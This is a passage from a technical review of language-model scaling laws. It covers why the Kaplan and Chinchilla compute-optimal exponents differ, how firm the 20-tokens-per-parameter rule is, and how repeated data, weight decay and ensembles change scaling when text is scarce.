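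Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, while DeepMind included them. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to a model's width. If depth grows along with width, the number of other parameters grows as the cube of the width. Pearce and Song therefore wrote

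total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N now excludes the embeddings and the constant comes from DeepMind's models. Embeddings make up about 5% of the total when N is a billion, half when N is 10 million, and more than 80% when N is a million. Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so many of them consisted mostly of parameters that the team did not count.

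This changes the apparent parameter exponent. In very small models, the total grows only as N^(1/3), so a loss that falls with the total as a power α seems to fall with N as a power α/3. The quantity with the smaller exponent has to grow faster, and with the refitted coefficients the best N grows as

C^(0.3658 / (0.3478/3 + 0.3658)) ≈ C^0.76

instead of C^0.51. Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the DeepMind formula over the 2020 range of sizes and measured compute without embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent came out at 0.78 with the refitted coefficients and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

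In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then made corrections one at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. A second collection gave nearly the same exponents.

| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter over the range of budgets |
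|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embeddings. The omission understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

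Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a 3,000-step warmup for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens in the reproduction. For small models, that was at least as long as the best total training run. These models needed extra tokens to finish the warmup, so the best amount of data looked too large at small budgets and then seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter.

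The remaining problem was the batch size. With batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for batch size, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the 0.73 they recommended. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's smoothing settings for each model size. They found that the 2020 settings had raised the loss of small runs far more than that of large ones. The shorter warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small budgets but made little difference at larger ones.

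The two explanations overlap, since both involve the layers that connect the model to its vocabulary. But counting the last layer accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.34 drop in the exponent, so parameter counting can't explain the whole drop in these experiments. Pearce and Song could rely on one cause partly because they were trying to explain an exponent of 0.73, which already included the correction for batch size.

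Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement in transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, without changing the learning-rate schedule. When they counted embeddings, N and D grew with compute at nearly the same rate. When they excluded embeddings, the exponents were 0.74 for N and 0.39 for D. The 0.74 closely matches Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 result, but the 0.39 is well above their 0.27. The two exponents should also sum to about 1, because compute is proportional to N × D, but they sum to 1.13. Embeddings make up an especially large share of such shallow models, so the experiment shows that the counting effect can be large enough to produce the disagreement, but it is weaker evidence of how much the effect contributed to the 2020 result.

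### How firm is twenty tokens per parameter?

DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their listed dimensions. None matched the published figure, and the differences averaged 7.4%, with a maximum of 15.2%. Refitting the additive form with the recalculated sizes still gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and the ratio varied even less with compute.

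They then distorted the model sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, had a more harmful effect, giving parameter exponents from 0.20 to 0.48. If the data exponent stays at 0.37, the best N then grows anywhere from C^0.65 to C^0.43. Subtracting parameters moves the result towards Kaplan and colleagues' answer, as leaving out embeddings does. These tests show that the ratio stays roughly constant despite moderate errors in model size. They all use the additive form and the same recovered losses, so they can't show whether this would hold with a different formula or different data.

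Other training set-ups give different ratios. Porian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the developer DeepSeek in which N grew as C^0.58 on one collection of text. DeepSeek attributed this to the text's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. When Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterisation, N grew only as C^0.42 and D as C^0.58, so the best number of tokens per parameter would double with each hundredfold increase in compute. They call this evidence, which comes from models with two and four layers, preliminary.

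The strongest challenge to a constant ratio is Farseer, the set of about 1,000 models that Li and colleagues trained in 2025. Their formula is

loss = U(N) + B(N) × D^(−A(N))

where U, B and A are smooth functions of model size, so each size has its own floor, coefficient and data exponent. It has nine constants, and the additive form has five. On combinations of N and D outside the fitted range, including a model with 25 billion parameters, its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive form. According to this formula, 20 tokens per parameter is about right for budgets between 10^20 and 10^21 operations, and the best ratio rises steadily above that.

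DeepMind's data showed a hint of the same trend. The best model size grew more slowly at high budgets than a single power law allows, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets. The way Li and colleagues counted parameters does not explain the rise either, because leaving out embeddings, as they did, should make the ratio fall.

But Liu and Gore reached the opposite conclusion using the Farseer models. They grouped runs with similar compute C, found the best parameter count N in each group, and saw that N grew as C^0.5, which means the ratio of data to parameters stays constant. Their theory of fixed exponents predicts this, with the value of the ratio depending on the text and the architecture.

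The same runs can support both readings because the loss changes little near the best split. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 18 to 93 tokens per parameter at a fixed compute budget raises the loss by only 0.3%. That is less than the 0.50% average error of the Farseer formula's predictions, although errors for neighbouring runs probably partly cancel. A formula can therefore predict losses very well and still be wrong about the best ratio.

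More complex formulas don't always predict better. Videau and colleagues combined the additive form's separate exponents with an interaction between parameter count and training set size, like the one in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. On the Farseer runs, this cut the prediction error for larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%, but at the most distant scales it only cut the error from 2.46% to 2.32%. The plain additive form did much better at those scales when they fitted it to differences between runs.

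The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a convenient default. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration based on actual runs rather than a number that follows neatly from the fitted coefficients. It remains a common choice for scaling experiments, and the largest Delphi model of 2026 was close to it, with 24 tokens per parameter.

### Smaller models that cost less to run

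All these rules minimise the loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer also pays each time someone uses the model, and that cost grows with N but not with D. Chinchilla therefore cost about a quarter as much to run as Gopher. An analysis by Sardana and Frankle, cited by Porian and colleagues, shows that including the expected cost of use shifts the best choice towards smaller models trained on more data.

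The refitted formula gives a rough idea of the amounts. Each model below would reach the same loss of 1.974.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1 |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 93 | 1.26 times |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 times |

Halving the model adds about 1.5 × 10^23 operations to training but saves about 7.3 × 10^10 operations, two per removed parameter, on every token it later processes. The smaller model therefore uses less total compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use. It has 93 training tokens per parameter, which coincidentally matches the split from DeepMind's rounded coefficients.

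Halving the model again is much less attractive. The 18-billion-parameter model would have to process more than 50 trillion tokens before it used less total compute than the 37-billion-parameter one. Below about 11 billion parameters, the N term alone would keep the loss too high, however much text was used. The last row of the table is the least reliable because its ratio of data to parameters is extreme, and the additive form fits worst there.

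By 2024, developers were increasingly training models on more tokens per parameter than was compute-optimal, and Porian and colleagues cited Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B as examples that year. Li and colleagues note that more recent models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, were trained in a way consistent with the rising ratio in their formula. This is weak support for the formula, because a developer who expects heavy use of a model would choose a high ratio even if 20 tokens per parameter were optimal for training at every budget.

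## What do the curves say when data are scarce and compute is plentiful?

The rules for splitting a compute budget assume that a developer can always get more text. Hestness and colleagues instead started from a fixed data set and looked for the lowest error any network could reach on it. Their question matters again because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates, based on studies from 2024, that compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year.

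If parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, four times the compute calls for twice the text. If compute quadrupled every year, a developer would want 32 times as much text after five years, while the web would hold about 16% more. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast that training sets would match all public human-written text in size in 2026. In many languages, text ran short long ago. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that one filtered web collection has on the order of 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

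### When D stops growing

In the additive form, the data term is constant when D is fixed, so the loss can't fall below E + B × D^(−β), however large the network. The table applies the refitted Chinchilla coefficients to a dataset of 200 million tokens. Those coefficients come from runs on far more text, so the numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve.

| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
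|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 1.92 | 5.51 |
| 300 million | 0.54 | 1.92 | 4.28 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.32 | 1.92 | 4.05 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.92 | 3.73 |

Ten million parameters is roughly the compute-optimal size for this much text. Growing the network beyond 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by at most 0.32, while doubling the text would lower the loss in every row by 0.43. In practice the gain from doubling varies between rows, since Xu and colleagues found that extra text helps large networks more than small ones.

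### What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again, but the single-pass formulas don't cover this because they assume that the number of unique tokens equals the number of tokens processed. The formula predicts no benefit from extra passes if D counts only unique tokens, and the same benefit from a repeated token as from a new one if D counts every token processed.

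Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two roles. They write T for the tokens processed, counting repeats, and keep D for unique tokens:

h = a × N^(−α) + b × T^(−β) + c × N^γ × D^(−δ)

The three terms represent the error from a network that is too small, from training that is too short, and from overfitting. As h increases, the loss rises from the irreducible level towards the guessing level. The overfitting term grows with N, so a network can be too large for the text it is trained on. The additive form doesn't allow for this.

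The best-known measurements of repetition are from 2023. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four passes cost almost nothing compared with fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would do the same work:

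effective data = D + 15 × D × (1 − e^(−r/15))

Here r is the number of passes after the first.

| Passes | Effective data |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × D |
| 16 | 10.5 × D |
| 40 | 14.9 × D |
| Unlimited | 16 × D |

Repeated tokens lose their value gradually, and most of the decline comes after the fourth pass. But the 2023 formula can't describe a network that gets worse with more passes, as some in that study did. Kim and colleagues point out that the fit left out most of the runs that overfitted.

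Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. For each repeated run, they worked out how much fresh text a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes when networks processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, repeating the data left the loss higher than it was after a single pass.

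The extra loss from using repeated instead of fresh text was nearly proportional to

(passes − 1) × N / D

Doubling the size of the network on the same text therefore roughly doubles the harm from repeating it. On a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. Repeating each portion several times in a row was far worse than repeatedly going through the whole collection. But Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, so the limits they found may depend as much on the training recipe as on the text.

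### Training with no compute limit

Kim and colleagues tested how much the training recipe matters without limiting compute. They took 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss on new text that any amount of training could reach.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss fell and then rose again as passes over the training data increased. It also rose when networks got too large, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75 nats per token.

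They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest network and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Now each larger network did better than the last, and with N in billions the losses followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 × N^(−1.02)

A network with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the 3.43 estimated for a single network of unlimited size, so adding parameters could help only slightly. The next step was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging cancels the errors that the networks don't share, and the variance of those errors falls as 1/K for K networks. The measured gap between the ensemble and its own limit shrank at close to that rate as K grew. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters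 each did better than 3.43.

Members of a large ensemble should also overfit more than a single network should. Halving the weight decay and doubling the passes over the data made a single network worse but lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of networks this size from 3.34 to 3.27. Letting both the number and size of the networks grow lowered the limit to 3.17.

To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Their fitted curve for that recipe has an exponent of about 0.235 and a floor of about 1.93, which gives

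((3.75 − 1.93) / (3.17 − 1.93))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

| Recipe | Estimated limit | Data gain at the limit | Data gain of the best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensembles of growing networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is the safer one. The 3.17 comes from extrapolating ensembles of up to five members to infinitely many, and then extrapolating from four network sizes to unlimited size. The second step fits a curve with three constants to only four points, so a mistake would be very hard to notice.

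An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single network, but one network can be trained to keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Eight 300-million-parameter networks reached a loss of 3.32 together, compared with 3.57 for the best one alone. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter network on the mixture. The new network reached a loss of 3.36.

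### How much depends on the recipe

Later work found further gains, so the loss of 3.17 was not a limit set by the text. Kim and colleagues had kept the batch size fixed, but Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it for a 1.5-billion-parameter network on a billion unique tokens. Cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Regrouping the documents on each pass and applying weight decay to shared input and output embeddings lowered the loss further, to 2.95, with 32 passes. Networks of similar size in Chai and Xiong's experiments, also on a billion tokens, did best after about four passes. The two studies also used different text and optimisers, but the eightfold gap makes it hard to treat the number of useful passes as a property of the data.

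Poor regularisation can also distort comparisons between kinds of model. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words, had seemed to learn more from scarce text than models that predict the next word. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-word prediction. With strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which are about equal because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. Training next-word models on masked copies of the text as well as the originals still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

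The advice on spending compute changed along with the recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended adding passes slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty and concluded that, beyond some budget, a larger network with fewer passes is better. But Baron and colleagues noticed that for 100 million tokens this newer formula predicts a best achievable loss that rises with compute beyond about 10^19 operations. That can't be a fact about the text, since a developer can always leave compute unused. They traced it partly to a fixed weight decay and found that the best setting varies as

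D^(−0.87) × N^(0.40) × passes^(0.66)

With this rule and ensembles, the loss kept falling, from 3.27 at 10^19 operations to below 3.20 at 10^20. The older recipe never got below 3.35. With the rule alone, the loss still began to rise eventually.

Ensembles need a great deal of spare compute, however. Baron and colleagues estimate that training even two members on 100 million tokens is worthwhile only above about 2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 7,000 times what a single pass over those tokens would use at 20 tokens per parameter.

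### Would the 2017 exponents change?

Hestness and colleagues removed weight decay from their networks, and for translation they also removed ensembles and artificially generated training data. These are the tools that help most when data are scarce, so the 2017 curves probably lie above the lowest error possible at each D. Using the tools would change the slope of the curves only if they helped more at some data sizes than at others.

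The best evidence suggests that the slope would stay about the same. Kim and colleagues repeated their search at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and all three recipes had data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Better regularisation had about the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant. If it did the same for the 2017 word models, a multiple of 2.29 would lower the loss by about 5% at every D and leave the exponent at 0.066. The 2017 translation networks also had similar exponents with and without dropout. This evidence is weak because each of the newer curves has only four points over an eightfold range, and the standard recipe still included some weight decay.

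The difference between 0.066 and 0.23 is mostly about the floor. Xu and colleagues' fit for an unlimited network is

loss = 0.306 + 2.249 × D^(−0.125)

with D in billions of unique tokens. The exponent is about half of Kim and colleagues' value, and the floor is far lower. At 200 million tokens, though, the total loss on log-log axes has a slope of about 0.11 on this curve and 0.10 on the other. The two groups nearly agree about how much more text would help and disagree about where the improvement ends.

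The learning rate may affect the exponent more than regularisation does. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports that fixed and gradually falling learning rates gave different exponents, and that weight penalties and dropout did not make the curves more regular.

The 2017 exponents for how network size grows with training set size D are much less likely to hold, because they require a best network size for each D. With well-tuned weight decay, Kim and colleagues found no such size within the range they tested.

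### Are training steps the real limit?

Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of optimisation steps rather than the amount of unique data. In their theory, the softmax slows learning, and more data helps in single-pass training mainly because it allows more steps. If they are right, a developer with a large and varied enough text collection could lower the loss by training for more steps on the same text. Liu and Gore report no experiments with repeated data.

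The first few passes fit this view well, since a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text, but later passes don't. Min compared batches of 64 sequences with batches of 16, which gave four times as many steps per pass. In later passes, the smaller batch had lower loss on the training text but higher loss on new text. The optimiser was still making progress, but the network was learning details of the training text that didn't carry over to new text.

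The data exponents are also evidence against the theory. Kim and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss, so a shortage of steps did not limit their networks, yet the exponent was still below 1/3. A single pass can't give a lower loss than the best number of passes over the same text, so if the exponent were 0.23 at every scale, the loss from single-pass training could not keep falling with an exponent of 1/3. This evidence does not refute the theory, because there are so few points and the floor is so uncertain.

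Liu and Gore could reply that a few hundred million tokens are too few for their claim to apply. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives this some support by proving, for a simple linear model, that the maximum gain from repeating a data set grows with the logarithm of its size. But if the maximum gain were proportional to that logarithm, going from 200 million to 10 trillion tokens would multiply it by only about 1.6.

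Min's fitted curves extrapolate to a far higher number, about 214 useful passes for a 70-billion-parameter network on 10 trillion unique tokens. That would take 340 million steps, or nearly 23 years on about 6,000 GPUs. The number of steps would be the limit at that scale, because each step depends on the one before. Min offers the 214-pass figure only as an illustration, since the largest network in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.
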